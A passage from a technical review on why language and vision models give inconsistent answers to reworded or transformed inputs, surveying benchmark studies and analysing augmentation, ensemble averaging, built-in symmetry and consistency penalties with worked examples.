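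Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest of these tests in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They used GPT-4o mini to write five rewordings of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They then gave all the versions to 34 models, keeping the four answer options in the same order, and recorded the option to which each model assigned the highest probability.

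Averaged over the models, 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark, got at least two different answers across the six wordings. Three different answers were rare (1.6% to 4.8% of questions), and fewer than 1% of questions got all four. If changes were independent, the 15% to 30% figure would correspond to a 3% to 7% chance that any one rewording changes the answer. Changes presumably cluster on questions where the model is unsure, so the actual chance is probably higher.

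Six of the 34 models have nearly the same accuracy as one another on every benchmark, between 22% and 27%, as would happen if each of them always chose the same option number. Such a model is perfectly consistent because rewording a question never changes its answer. If these six did always choose the same option, they lowered the average rate of conflicting answers, and the other 28 models gave conflicting answers to about 18% to 36% of questions.

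They may also explain a result that puzzled Lunardi and colleagues. Among models of up to 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones tended to be less consistent (a correlation of −0.51), while among larger models the more accurate ones tended to be more consistent (+0.79).

The weak point of this study is its rewordings, which Lunardi and colleagues had not yet checked by hand. Some of the 15% to 30% may therefore be due to flawed rewordings. They defended the quality of the rewordings partly by noting that models gave more distinct answers as the number of rewordings grew, but adding a rewording can never reduce the number of distinct answers, whether or not it keeps the meaning. They also found the same average accuracy, 54%, on the first and the fifth rewording of each question, which we would expect if both were good or if both were equally flawed.

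### Rewordings that passed the checks

The July 2026 study with filtered rewordings and deterministic decoding covers 13 models and asks for free-form answers. Its four benchmarks are SimpleQA (1,129 short factual questions), TruthfulQA (511 questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K (989 school mathematics problems) and MATH-500 (152 harder ones). For GPT-4.1, one of the stronger models, the results were:

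| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, most common result | Mismatch rate | Questions with conflicting results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.9% | 4.9% | 7.7% |

On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original and reworded questions differs by 0.1 percentage points, but its results differ on 14% of the questions. The accuracies are close because it got nearly equal numbers of questions right only in the original wording and only in the reworded version.

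The highest rates in the study, a 23% mismatch rate and conflicting results on 47% of questions, both came from small Qwen 3 models. The factual benchmarks grade each response as right, wrong or not attempted, so a mismatch does not always involve a right answer. Qwen 3 with 1.7 billion parameters had a mismatch rate of 21.8% on SimpleQA but was right on only about 1% of questions. Nearly all of those mismatches must therefore be switches between a wrong answer and no answer. These switches are still inconsistent, but the model was not right under either wording.

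Faulty rewordings may also explain part of the GSM8K figures. For all 13 models, from the smallest Qwen to GPT-4.1, average accuracy over all the wordings was 3 to 6 points lower than accuracy on the original. The drop barely depended on the model's ability, as we would expect if about one rewording in twenty had lost a detail needed for the calculation. Models that had memorised the original problems could show a similar drop. One bad rewording is enough to create a conflict, so the 15.1% for GPT-4.1 is probably too high. The 3.1% is more reliable because a single bad rewording seldom changes the most common result.

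*Same Question, Different Answers* interprets a right answer to at least one wording of a question as a sign that the model has the knowledge but cannot reliably retrieve it. In some cases, accuracy was 30 points higher when a question counted as correct if any wording got the right answer. Luck can also produce such a gap, since someone who guesses at random among four options for each of six wordings is right at least once 82% of the time. Lucky guesses are much rarer when the answer is a name or a date, so the interpretation is more plausible for SimpleQA than it would be for a multiple-choice test.

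In the same study, models reworded each question themselves before answering, in an attempt to recover this knowledge. On a subset of SimpleQA, six of seven models then gave more right answers, but the gains were small. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2% right to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined far fewer questions. GPT-4.1 gained 2.4 points with almost no extra errors. GPT-4o was the one model that got worse, losing 2.5 points.

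### A neutral sentence before the question

Adding an irrelevant sentence before a question, instead of rewording it, avoids the risk of changing its meaning. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) kept each question's wording and put a sentence on the same topic before it. For example, they put "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. They sampled 30 answers with and without such sentences and measured how much the two sets of answers differed. Because they compared whole sets, a model that gives two different answers to a question does not count as inconsistent if it gives them in the same proportions with and without the added sentence.

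Stable answers were more often right. When a question that a model answered correctly was compared with one it answered wrongly, the correctly answered question had the higher stability score about 82% of the time on SimpleQA and 92% of the time on simple arithmetic problems, averaged over 16 models. Chance would be 50%. Agreement across rewordings predicted correctness slightly less well, at 77% and 84%. Some wrong answers are stable, but an unstable answer is still a useful warning, even when the right answer is unknown.

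Wu, Jiang and Aragam also report that newer models are more consistent. They plotted 26 models by release date on one benchmark, high-school statistics questions, and consistency scores tended to rise. Of their six benchmarks, this is the one on which stability was least related to correctness (60%, not far above chance). The trend is therefore weak evidence on whether newer models are stable because they know more.

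### Larger models and longer reasoning

The six Qwen 3 models come from one family and differ mainly in size, which makes them the cleanest comparison:

| Parameters | Accuracy, TruthfulQA | Mismatch, TruthfulQA | Accuracy, GSM8K | Mismatch, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 20.4% | 21.9% | 62.7% | 17.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 16.9% | 23.1% | 83.1% | 11.4% |
| 4 billion | 35.7% | 19.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
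| 8 billion | 47.4% | 15.7% | 93.2% | 4.8% |
| 14 billion | 62.6% | 11.7% | 94.6% | 3.3% |
| 32 billion | 65.2% | 13.7% | 94.2% | 4.1% |

Larger models changed their results less often, up to 14 billion parameters. On GSM8K, most of this improvement follows from their higher accuracy. By the accuracy bound given earlier, the mismatch rate can't exceed the sum of the two error rates. At every model size, the mismatch rate was between 23% and 32% of this maximum, with no downward trend as size increased. The larger models made fewer errors, but their errors depended on the wording about as much as those of smaller models.

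*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) compared model sizes on a different set of questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each reworded multiple-choice questions, and every wording appeared with its options in eight different orders. Choi kept a question only if Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was right in all eight orders for one or two of the three wordings. This left 24% of the general knowledge questions and 39% of the mathematics questions. These shares are a rough measure of how often the small Llama model is inconsistent, though a strict one, because a wording fails if the model gets even one order wrong.

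Choi then measured how much each model's accuracy on a question varied between the wordings. On general knowledge, the average standard deviation was 0.22 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, 0.107 for the 70-billion one and 0.104 for the 405-billion one. The questions were selected because the 8-billion model had been inconsistent on them, which exaggerates its disadvantage. Comparing the two larger models is fairer, and they varied by almost the same amount on general knowledge. On mathematics, the 405-billion model varied less (0.074) than the 70-billion one (0.116). Larger models did not always vary less on mathematics, however, since Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters (0.045) varied less than its 30-billion-parameter relative (0.061).

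Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before answering makes models more consistent, perhaps because models have changed. The Qwen 3 models were more accurate and had fewer mismatches when they wrote out a long chain of reasoning first, but they were still considerably inconsistent. Lunardi and colleagues had earlier prompted their models to reason along five paths and take a majority vote. Accuracy typically rose by less than 3%, and consistency fell by about 7%. Many of those older models could not follow the instruction reliably, whereas the developers of Qwen 3 trained it to reason at length.

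### Humanity's First Exam

The newest models tested in *Same Question, Different Answers* were GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, both from 2025. The closest evidence for models from late 2026 comes from a benchmark of easy questions that Google DeepMind released in November, described in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026). Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four, with each family built from one seed question. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

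*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports results for 18 models on families of four prompts. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and all five solved every family at least once. The strict score counts a family only if the model answers all four prompts correctly in each of four tries, for 16 correct answers. On this score, the same five models averaged 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. For all 18 models, the share of families solved at least once exceeded the strict score, by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The best model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 73.7%.

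The strict score measures whether a model is right on a group of related questions. None of these figures measures how often a model changes its answer when a question is reworded. According to Faisal, the variants change the wording, the objects or the layout while the underlying logic stays the same. Only a change of wording alone is sure to keep the right answer the same. For example, a new picture with three steamless mugs instead of four keeps the logic but changes the right answer, so a model that gave the same answer to both pictures would be wrong about one of them.

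It also combines two kinds of failure. Suppose one model gets each of the four prompts right on three tries out of four, and another always gets the same three prompts right and always fails the fourth. Both give 12 right answers out of 16 and fail the family. The first model's errors come from random sampling, and it might answer all four prompts consistently under deterministic decoding. The second model's errors come from differences between the prompts, which is the inconsistency that rewording studies try to isolate.

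Some of the fall from 97% to 86% is expected, because getting 16 answers right is harder than getting one right. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right in only 70% of families. It actually did so in 92.4%, so its errors must cluster in a small number of families that are hard for it.

Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that were hard for models. A seed qualified only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong in four tries, so the error rates are higher than we should expect on ordinary easy questions. At least three of four human raters got each seed right, but their average accuracy was only 90.8%, lower than that of the leading models.

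### Is there a floor?

The argument that the gap is closing is based on accuracy. As models approach 100% accuracy on a set of questions, they can contradict themselves on fewer of them. On school mathematics, the better models of 2025 had already reduced mismatches to 3% or 4%. Training on more data and reasoning before answering should both reduce mismatches further.

The argument that inconsistency has a floor is that progress has been slower where accuracy is lower. Going from 14 to 32 billion parameters did not make Qwen 3 more consistent on TruthfulQA, and going from 70 to 405 billion did little for Llama on general knowledge. In Humanity's First Exam, 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects 23% (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI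 reliability*). Extra reasoning helped much less with visual errors than with text, since writing out more steps cannot restore a detail that the model misread at the start.

Each case holds for a different kind of question. Inconsistency has become rare on questions that models nearly always get right, and the set of such questions keeps growing. There is less reason to expect improvement on questions at the limit of what a model knows, such as the obscure facts in SimpleQA. A larger model can answer harder questions, but people then ask it harder ones. The exam's visual failures are good evidence that models still make errors on some easy tasks, but weak evidence about how they handle reworded text.

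### Why the rates do not identify a cause

These rates fit the argument that cross-entropy does not enforce consistency, but they can't show that cross-entropy alone is responsible. Developers usually train current models first on next-word prediction and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Both objectives score each input separately, as Pres and colleagues point out, so neither directly rewards agreement between two wordings. A finished model's rate of inconsistency doesn't reveal how much each stage contributed, or whether reinforcement learning reduced or increased the inconsistency from the first stage.

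Most developers do not publish their training data, so it is often unclear whether a benchmark's questions were in it. If they were, a model may have memorised the answers to the original wordings. Memorisation would help explain why 28 of the 34 models in Lunardi and colleagues' study did better on the original wording of the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU than on a typical mix of wordings. Such drops tended to be more common on older benchmarks, which have had more time to leak into training data, but with only six benchmarks the correlation (−0.33) was not statistically significant.

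Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) avoided this uncertainty in *Causal Understanding by LLMs* by using models with public training data. Six of the seven models had been trained on a collection that includes the medical abstracts used in the test. The task was to classify the causal claim in a sentence from an abstract. Accuracy on the original and reworded sentences differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. But the six models were right only 18% to 25% of the time, no better than the 25% expected from guessing, so rewording had little room to lower their accuracy.

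To isolate the effect of cross-entropy, researchers would have to train models that differ only in their objective, on data where they control how often each question appears in more than one wording. Berglund and colleagues had this kind of control over their data because they invented celebrities and chose the order of every fact.

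## Does training on transformed copies make a model invariant on new inputs?

Training on transformed copies makes a model largely consistent on new inputs that resemble its training data, but this consistency is much less reliable on other kinds of input. The loss now includes the model's outputs on the transformed copies, but it constrains outputs on all other inputs no more than ordinary training does.

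### What the augmented loss fixes

With augmentation by a finite group $G$, the cross-entropy loss becomes

$$\hat{R}_{\text{aug}}(f)=-\frac{1}{n|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{g\in G}\log p(y_i\mid gx_i).$$

If the group is large, training draws a few transformations at random for each example instead of using them all.

No term in the loss is negative, so a low enough loss means the model labels every copy correctly. If the right label gets a probability of 0.5 or less on some copy, that copy adds at least $\ln 2\approx0.693$ to the sum. Ten photographs under the four quarter turns give 40 terms. An average loss below 0.693/40 = 0.0173 therefore ensures that the model labels all 40 images correctly and so is consistent on all ten training orbits.

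The model's outputs on an eleventh photograph do not appear in the loss. If there are two possible labels and the model class can produce every labelling, a model can label the four versions of that photograph in 16 ways, only two of which give all four the same label. Augmenting the first ten photographs rules out none of the 16.

Augmentation does provide coverage for new photographs, with $C=1$ if every rotated version is equally common. By the accuracy bound, a model that errs on 6% of randomly rotated test images can then give different answers to at most 12% of pairs of versions. But this limit applies only to the distribution on which the error rate is low.

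### A symmetric loss can have asymmetric minimisers

*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* explains that augmentation minimises a symmetrised risk without requiring the function itself to be symmetric. Replacing any function $f$ with $x\mapsto f(hx)$, for some fixed $h$ in the group, only reorders the terms within each orbit, so the augmented loss stays the same. If $f$ is a minimiser, then $x\mapsto f(hx)$ is too. If there is only one minimiser, it must therefore be invariant, by the same argument as for the Hopfield networks. The paper proves this for linear models with a strictly convex loss, provided that the inputs span the whole space. A deep network usually has many minimisers, and the symmetry can map them to one another without any of them being invariant.

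Even a linear model can fail to become invariant if the training inputs do not span the input space. Let the logit be $ac+bs+du$, where $c$ is the content, $s$ and $u$ are two style features, and the transformation flips the signs of $s$ and $u$. The augmented training set contains all four combinations of $c=\pm1$ and $s=\pm1$, but $u$ is always 0. Training drives $b$ to zero. The gradient for $d$ is zero, so $d$ keeps its random starting value, say 0.8.

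Suppose $a$ has reached 6. The model is now invariant on every input like those in training. But it gives a new kind of picture, with $c=0.1$, $s=1$ and $u=1$, a logit of 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, and gives the flipped copy a logit of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The model therefore assigns the two pictures opposite labels, no matter how many pictures with $u=0$ the training set contains.

### From rotated digits to rotated clothes

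*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* also tests this on real images. It trains fully connected networks on either MNIST's digits or FashionMNIST's small pictures of clothes, with quarter turns as augmentation. Each network's outputs varied little across the four rotations of a new image from its own dataset. But as the digit network's outputs became more stable on rotated digits, they varied more on rotated clothes. The network's growing confidence may explain part of that rise, because a network at the start of training gives similar outputs to every image.

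Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, trained convolutional networks on rotated images of clothing and tested them on images of digits. No clothing label is correct for a 7, but an invariant network would still give a 7 the same label at every angle. With quarter turns, a single network gave about 80% of the rotated digits the same label as the originals.

Even on familiar images, a network can give the same answer to two versions of an image for different reasons. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) compared networks trained with augmentation on the digits 0 to 8 with networks that have the symmetry built in. They measured half the squared distance between the logits of an image and its transformed copy. They also compared saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a prediction,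 after realigning the maps by rotating or shifting them.

| Transformation | Network | Accuracy | Logit difference | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turns | Augmented | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Quarter turns | Built-in symmetry | 94.6% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Sideways shifts | Augmented | 96.2% | 50.8 | 0.57 |
| Sideways shifts | Built-in symmetry | 96.6% | 0 | 1.00 |

Accuracy barely differs, but a logit difference of 98.6 corresponds to a typical distance of 14 between the two lists of logits. Cross-entropy does little to shrink this gap once both answers are right. With two labels, and a logit of 0 for the wrong one, a logit of 6 for the right label gives a loss of 0.0025 and a logit of 16 gives about 0.0000001, so making the two equal would barely reduce the loss.

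The low saliency similarity suggests that the augmented network learned separate features for each orientation, much like the specialised neurons that Jang and colleagues found. These features may not work on other images. When Moskalev and colleagues gradually blended the digits into pictures of clothes, the augmented network's invariance deteriorated rapidly, even with a slight blend, while the network with built-in invariance stayed invariant.

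### Why one study found that invariance carries over

Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, reached a milder conclusion. They trained ten convolutional networks on digits rotated in steps of 45 degrees, and all ten exceeded 98% accuracy. On several unfamiliar datasets, they then measured how far rotating an image moved its internal features, relative to the typical distance between the features of different images. The networks trained on rotated digits were far more invariant than untrained ones. Networks with built-in symmetry were slightly more invariant still, but this difference was small compared with the one between trained and untrained networks.

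When invariance was measured on output probabilities instead, the untrained networks were the most invariant and the augmented ones the least. The order probably reversed because only the first measure divides by the distance between different images. Suppose rotation moves an image's features by 0.1 in an untrained network that places different images 0.2 apart, and by 1 in a trained network that places them 10 apart. Rotation has a smaller absolute effect in the untrained network but a larger relative one (0.5 against 0.1). An untrained network's predictions barely change under rotation because they barely change with the input at all.

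Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of comparison. Kvinge and colleagues found that augmentation gives more invariant features than no training. The other experiments compare augmented networks with exact invariance, or with their own behaviour on familiar images. A network that changes its answer on a fifth of rotated digits can compare well with an untrained network but poorly with either of these standards. The networks also differed, since Moskalev and colleagues used fully connected ones. Kvinge and colleagues limit their claim to mild shifts, such as common image corruptions, and warn that apparent invariance on images from an entirely different domain may just be insensitivity.

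The pattern extends to larger vision models. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) reports that they are less equivariant on test images than on training images, and that the gap grows on unfamiliar data. Larger models, more data and better training methods increased equivariance more than did a smoothing step designed for that purpose. *SEIS* (2026) found that augmentation raised an invariance score from about 0.09 to 0.18 at the narrowest layer of a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. That test used the same family of transformations as training, so it shows that augmentation changes the features but not how far the change extends to other transformations.

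### Averaging over many networks

Augmentation guarantees equivariance on every input, including new ones, but only for the average output of many networks. Gerken and Kessel proved this for infinitely wide networks that start from random weights and train with squared error on every transformed copy of the training data. The guarantee holds throughout training.

For an invariant task and a fully connected network, the proof is short. The average prediction has the form

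$$\bar{f}(x)=\sum_j K(x,x_j)\,v_j,$$

where the $x_j$ are all the inputs in the augmented training set, $K$ is the kernel, and the weights $v_j$ depend only on the labels and on the kernel between training inputs.

1. Applying the same transformation to both inputs does not change the kernel, so $K(gx,x_j)=K(x,g^{-1}x_j)$.
2. The transformation $g^{-1}$ only reorders the augmented training set.
3. All members of an orbit have the same label and play the same role in the kernel, so they have the same $v_j$.

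The sum for $gx$ therefore contains the same terms as the sum for $x$ in a different order.

Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, removed the assumption of infinite width. Turning a photograph affects the output in the same way as a matching rearrangement of the network's weights. If the starting weights are independent Gaussians, the rearranged weights are as likely as the originals. The augmented loss is the same for both, so gradient descent moves them in matching ways and they remain equally likely throughout training. Every network therefore has an equally likely counterpart that gives the same output on the turned copy as the first gives on the original, so the average output across networks is the same for both images. This is the same argument that Brugiapaglia and colleagues made, with augmentation supplying a training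 set that the transformation leaves unchanged.

The theorem also covers stochastic gradient descent with randomly drawn transformations, and infinite groups such as all rotations. Its two main conditions are that the distribution of starting weights has the symmetry and that the architecture allows the rearranged weights. A convolutional filter with a lopsided shape violates the second condition, because a quarter turn moves some of its weights to positions where the filter has none.

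None of this makes a single network consistent. In the example with three weights, $d$ is equally likely to start at 0.8 or −0.8. The network that starts at 0.8 gives the new picture a logit of 1.4 and its flipped copy −0.2, and the network that starts at −0.8 does the reverse. Their average is 0.6 on both pictures, although each network classifies the two pictures differently. The average can still be wrong, since the theorem holds even before training, when the networks have learned nothing.

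In practice the average covers a finite number of networks. Gerken and Kessel measured how often digits kept their answer after rotation when the networks had trained on clothes:

| Model | Steps of 90° | Steps of 45° | Steps of 22.5° |
|---|---|---|---|
| One augmented network | 80% | 82% | 78% |
| Average of 100 augmented networks | 95% | 96% | 95% |
| Network with built-in symmetry | 100% | 96% | 94% |

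Even models with built-in symmetry are less than 100% consistent at the finer angles, because rotating a grid of pixels by 45 degrees requires interpolation. Nordenfors and Flinth averaged 1,000 small networks trained on rotated digits, and the average gave the same answer after rotation for 96% of photographs of animals and vehicles. With asymmetric filters and ordinary random initialization, the figure was still 89%. Their theorem does not fully explain why consistency stayed so high.

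Getting closer to the infinite average takes many more networks. If the networks' outputs on an input have a variance of 1, Gerken and Kessel's bound requires about 800 networks to bring the average within 0.1 of its limit with 99% probability. Halving that tolerance takes four times as many.

### When a generator supplies the copies

These theorems don't cover rewordings, because no rearrangement of a language model's weights has the same effect as rewording a sentence, and nobody can list every way to ask a question. Training instead uses a sample of rewordings from a generator, usually another language model. *The geometry of invariant learning* warns that if the distribution of transformations is badly chosen, the augmented loss can be a poor estimate of the true risk. A generator that never writes typos leaves them out of the sample, and one that changes a question's meaning pairs the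 new question with the wrong answer.

Robot control allows a clean test because some robot models train on only one wording per task. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model that turns a camera image and an instruction into movements. In one set of ten simulated tasks, it succeeded 85.6% of the time with the instructions from its training and 47.6% with paraphrases.

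They then trained the model further on the same demonstrations with paraphrased instructions. The effect of a paraphrase went from −38.0 points to +2.0. A control model that got the same extra training with the original instructions still lost 32.0 points, so the new wordings, not the extra training, made the difference. (Ordinary fine-tuning could in principle change sensitivity to wording by itself, the subject of *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026).) The improvement carried over to wordings withheld from training. The model's success still depended on its instructions as much as before, so it had not become consistent by ignoring them.

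One of the researchers judged that 78 of the 240 generated paraphrases used for testing (32%) changed the task, although a language model had approved them. The drop in performance on paraphrases stayed within its original margin of error when the researchers counted only those that kept the task the same, so bad paraphrases do not explain the drop.

Combining answers to several paraphrases worked less well than training. The original model chose an action for each of three paraphrases at every step and took the one closest to the other two. It succeeded 53.2% of the time. Combining answers reduces errors that differ between paraphrases, but these answers also shared an error, which combining does not remove.

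*CoTinyVLA* (2026) reports a similar benefit for a much smaller robot model. Its developers expanded 40 instructions into 800 paraphrases and, 80% of the time, trained on a paraphrase instead of the original. Without the paraphrases, the model scored 12.3 points lower on a benchmark's own reworded commands, but its scores on the benchmark's six other kinds of change stayed the same.

Both robot experiments used reworded instructions for tasks the model had already practised. Loosely speaking, these instructions are new members of the training orbits rather than new orbits. The experiments are good evidence that training on a sample of wordings can teach a model to handle other wordings of a familiar task. They do not test whether a model that has learned to ignore how instructions are worded for ten tasks will also do so for an eleventh.

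Gains for general language models look smaller. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, searched for the most harmful change to a prompt's internal representation that still preserved its meaning. They trained the model on these changed representations rather than on written paraphrases. Its win rate on the worst wordings in a benchmark was 0.5 to 4 percentage points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

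### Augmentation against built-in symmetry at scale

With enough data and computing power, augmentation might make built-in symmetry unnecessary. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* by training two kinds of transformer to predict how solid objects move when they collide. One was ordinary, and the other was equivariant to rotations, translations and reflections.

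With little data and thousands of passes through it, augmentation made the ordinary transformer as accurate as the equivariant one. With so much data that each example appeared only once, augmentation made no difference, presumably because new examples were no longer scarce. The equivariant model was then still ahead, with about half the loss for the same amount of computation. If $C$ now stands for the number of arithmetic operations in training, the fitted losses were

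$$L_{\text{ordinary}}=\frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}},\qquad L_{\text{equivariant}}=\frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}.$$

Over the range of the experiments, the ratio falls from 2.3 at $10^{16}$ operations to 1.8 at $10^{19}$. If the trends continued, the curves would cross near $10^{27}$ operations, but the exponents are uncertain enough that the ratio could also stay constant. Counting operations somewhat favours the equivariant model, because current hardware and software run ordinary transformers more efficiently.

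Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of built-in rotational symmetry grows with scale. Their networks predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. As computation $C$ increased, the loss fell in proportion to $C^{-0.14}$ for a network without built-in symmetry and $C^{-0.40}$ for the best equivariant one. Ten times the computation therefore cut the loss by 28% for the first network and 60% for the second. Adding five randomly rotated copies of each example did not change the first network's exponent. When they trained on 1% of the data for 100 passes, augmentation prevented overfitting, but the gap to the equivariant network kept growing.

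Symmetry alone cannot explain these exponents. A simpler network in the same comparison is also equivariant, but its exponent was only 0.17. The best network represents geometry in more detail, and increasing that detail within the same design improved its exponent further. So part of the advantage probably comes from better geometric features, which might also explain why Brehmer and colleagues found no clear difference in exponents.

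Both comparisons measure prediction error, which limits inconsistency only indirectly. If a model's mean squared error is $\varepsilon$ on both the original inputs and their rotated copies, the mean squared disagreement between its two predictions, after undoing the rotation, is at most $4\varepsilon$. More computation therefore makes an ordinary model more consistent on familiar inputs by making it more accurate, whereas an exactly equivariant model is fully consistent at any size.

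## What do consistency penalties and built-in symmetry guarantee?

Built-in symmetry guarantees that a model gives the same answer to every transformed version of an input, even an input unlike anything in its training data. A consistency penalty does not guarantee this, because training applies it to only a finite list of pairs. With either method, the model can still give the same wrong answer to every version.

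### Building the symmetry into the model

The simplest method takes any function $f$ and averages its outputs over the orbit of the input:

$$\bar f(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}f(gx).$$

The proof that $\bar f$ is invariant takes one line. For any operation $h$ in the group,

$$\bar f(hx)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}f(ghx)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g'\in G}f(g'x)=\bar f(x).$$

The middle step holds because $gh$ takes every value in the group exactly once as $g$ runs over the group. The proof doesn't depend on the weights, the loss or the training data, so it applies to both untrained and well-trained networks.

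Averaging can also lower the loss. The three-weight network in the previous section gave a new picture a logit of 1.4 and its flipped copy −0.2. If the right label is 1, the mean cross-entropy is 0.51. The averaged model gives both pictures a logit of 0.6, which lowers the loss to 0.44. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* proves that averaging never raises the expected loss if the data distribution has the same symmetry and the loss is convex, as cross-entropy is in the logits.

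Averaging a model's logits over transformed inputs can lower its accuracy even when it lowers its cross-entropy. Suppose a binary classifier's logits for the correct label are 1, 1, 1 and −5 on the four quarter turns of a photograph, so it is right on three of them. The average logit is −0.5, so the averaged model is wrong on all four. Mean cross-entropy still falls from 1.49 to 0.97.

Another method converts each input to a canonical form before passing it to the network. If $c$ maps all inputs in an orbit to the same member of that orbit, then $c(gx)=c(x)$, and $f(c(x))$ is invariant for any $f$. For the sign flip, $c(x)=|x|$ works. For quarter turns, a program could rotate each photograph until its brightest quadrant is at the top left. This takes one pass through the network instead of four. But if two quadrants are almost equally bright, a tiny change in lighting can change the rotation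 and give the network a very different image.

Designers can also tie weights together. Take an image of four pixels, with brightnesses $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ in order around a square, and a linear model with one weight for each. A quarter turn moves every pixel to the next corner, so the output stays the same for all images only if the four weights are equal. The model is then $w(a+b+c+d)$. It cannot distinguish two bright pixels side by side from two at opposite corners, because both images have the same total brightness.

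For this reason, networks usually combine equivariant layers with one invariant layer at the end. In the four-pixel example, an equivariant layer could compute the products of neighbouring pixels, $ab$, $bc$, $cd$ and $da$. A quarter turn only moves these products around the square, so their sum is invariant. If two pixels have brightness 1 and the other two have brightness 0, the sum is 1 when the bright pixels are neighbours and 0 when they are in opposite corners. In general, if $e$ is equivariant and $k$ is invariant, then $k(e(gx))=k(g\,e(x))=k(e(x))$.

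### What the guarantee costs

Averaging takes one pass through the network for each member of the group. Quarter turns take four passes, while rotations in steps of one degree take 360. Averaging over a random sample of the group takes fewer passes but gives only approximate symmetry.

The designer also has to know the right symmetry group, because a wrong choice destroys information. A classifier that is invariant to 180-degree rotations cannot tell 6s from 9s. If each 6 is as common as the 9 it turns into, and 6s and 9s make up 20% of the digits, the classifier's error rate cannot fall below 10%, however much data it trains on. Jacobsen and colleagues found networks that had learned to ignore differences that matter, and a designer who chooses the wrong group builds in the same fault.

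Averaging over small tilts avoids confusing 6s with 9s, but small tilts do not form a group, because two of them can add up to a large one. Suppose the model averages over seven angles, from −30 to 30 degrees in steps of 10. Tilting the image by 10 degrees keeps six of the seven versions in the average and replaces the one at −30 with one at 40. The averaged probability is therefore not invariant, but it can change by at most 1/7, or about 0.14.

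A program can't average over every rewording of a sentence, but it can try to reduce each request to a canonical form. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (Basu, 2026) does this so that a software assistant can reuse a stored plan when someone repeats a request in different words. The form consists of an action and a target, such as "retrieve" and "email", with details like the sender's name kept separately. A small trained classifier chooses the form and may give two wordings of the same request different forms, so the proof for canonical forms does not apply.

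Basu also tried keeping only the target. On a test with eight types of request, accuracy rose from 90.1% to 92.7%, partly because there were fewer forms to confuse. But the program could no longer distinguish checking email from sending it, which is the same mistake as treating 6 and 9 as the same digit.

### Adding a penalty to cross-entropy

A consistency penalty leaves the model's design alone and changes the loss:

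$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[-\log p(y_i\mid x_i)+\lambda\,D\big(p(\cdot\mid x_i),\,p(\cdot\mid gx_i)\big)\Big].$$

The divergence $D$ is zero when the two outputs are identical and grows as they move apart, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. One common choice averages the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions. With two labels, if the model gives the first label probability $p$ on the original and $q$ on the copy, this average is

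$$D=\tfrac12(p-q)\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right).$$

Take a photograph labelled "car" and an unlabelled copy rotated by a quarter turn. The table gives the loss for four models.

| Probability of "car" on the original | On the copy | Cross-entropy | Divergence | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 1.758 | 1.863 | 0.281 |
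| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.204 | 0 | 1.204 | 1.204 |

Cross-entropy alone cannot separate the first two models, but the penalty can, without a label for the copy. With $\lambda=1$, however, the model that wrongly answers "truck" to both images also has a lower loss than the second model, which gets the original right. That order reverses when $\lambda$ is below about 0.63. The first model has the lowest loss at any $\lambda$, so the trade-off matters only when training fails to find a model that is both right and consistent.

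### The case for scoring outputs together

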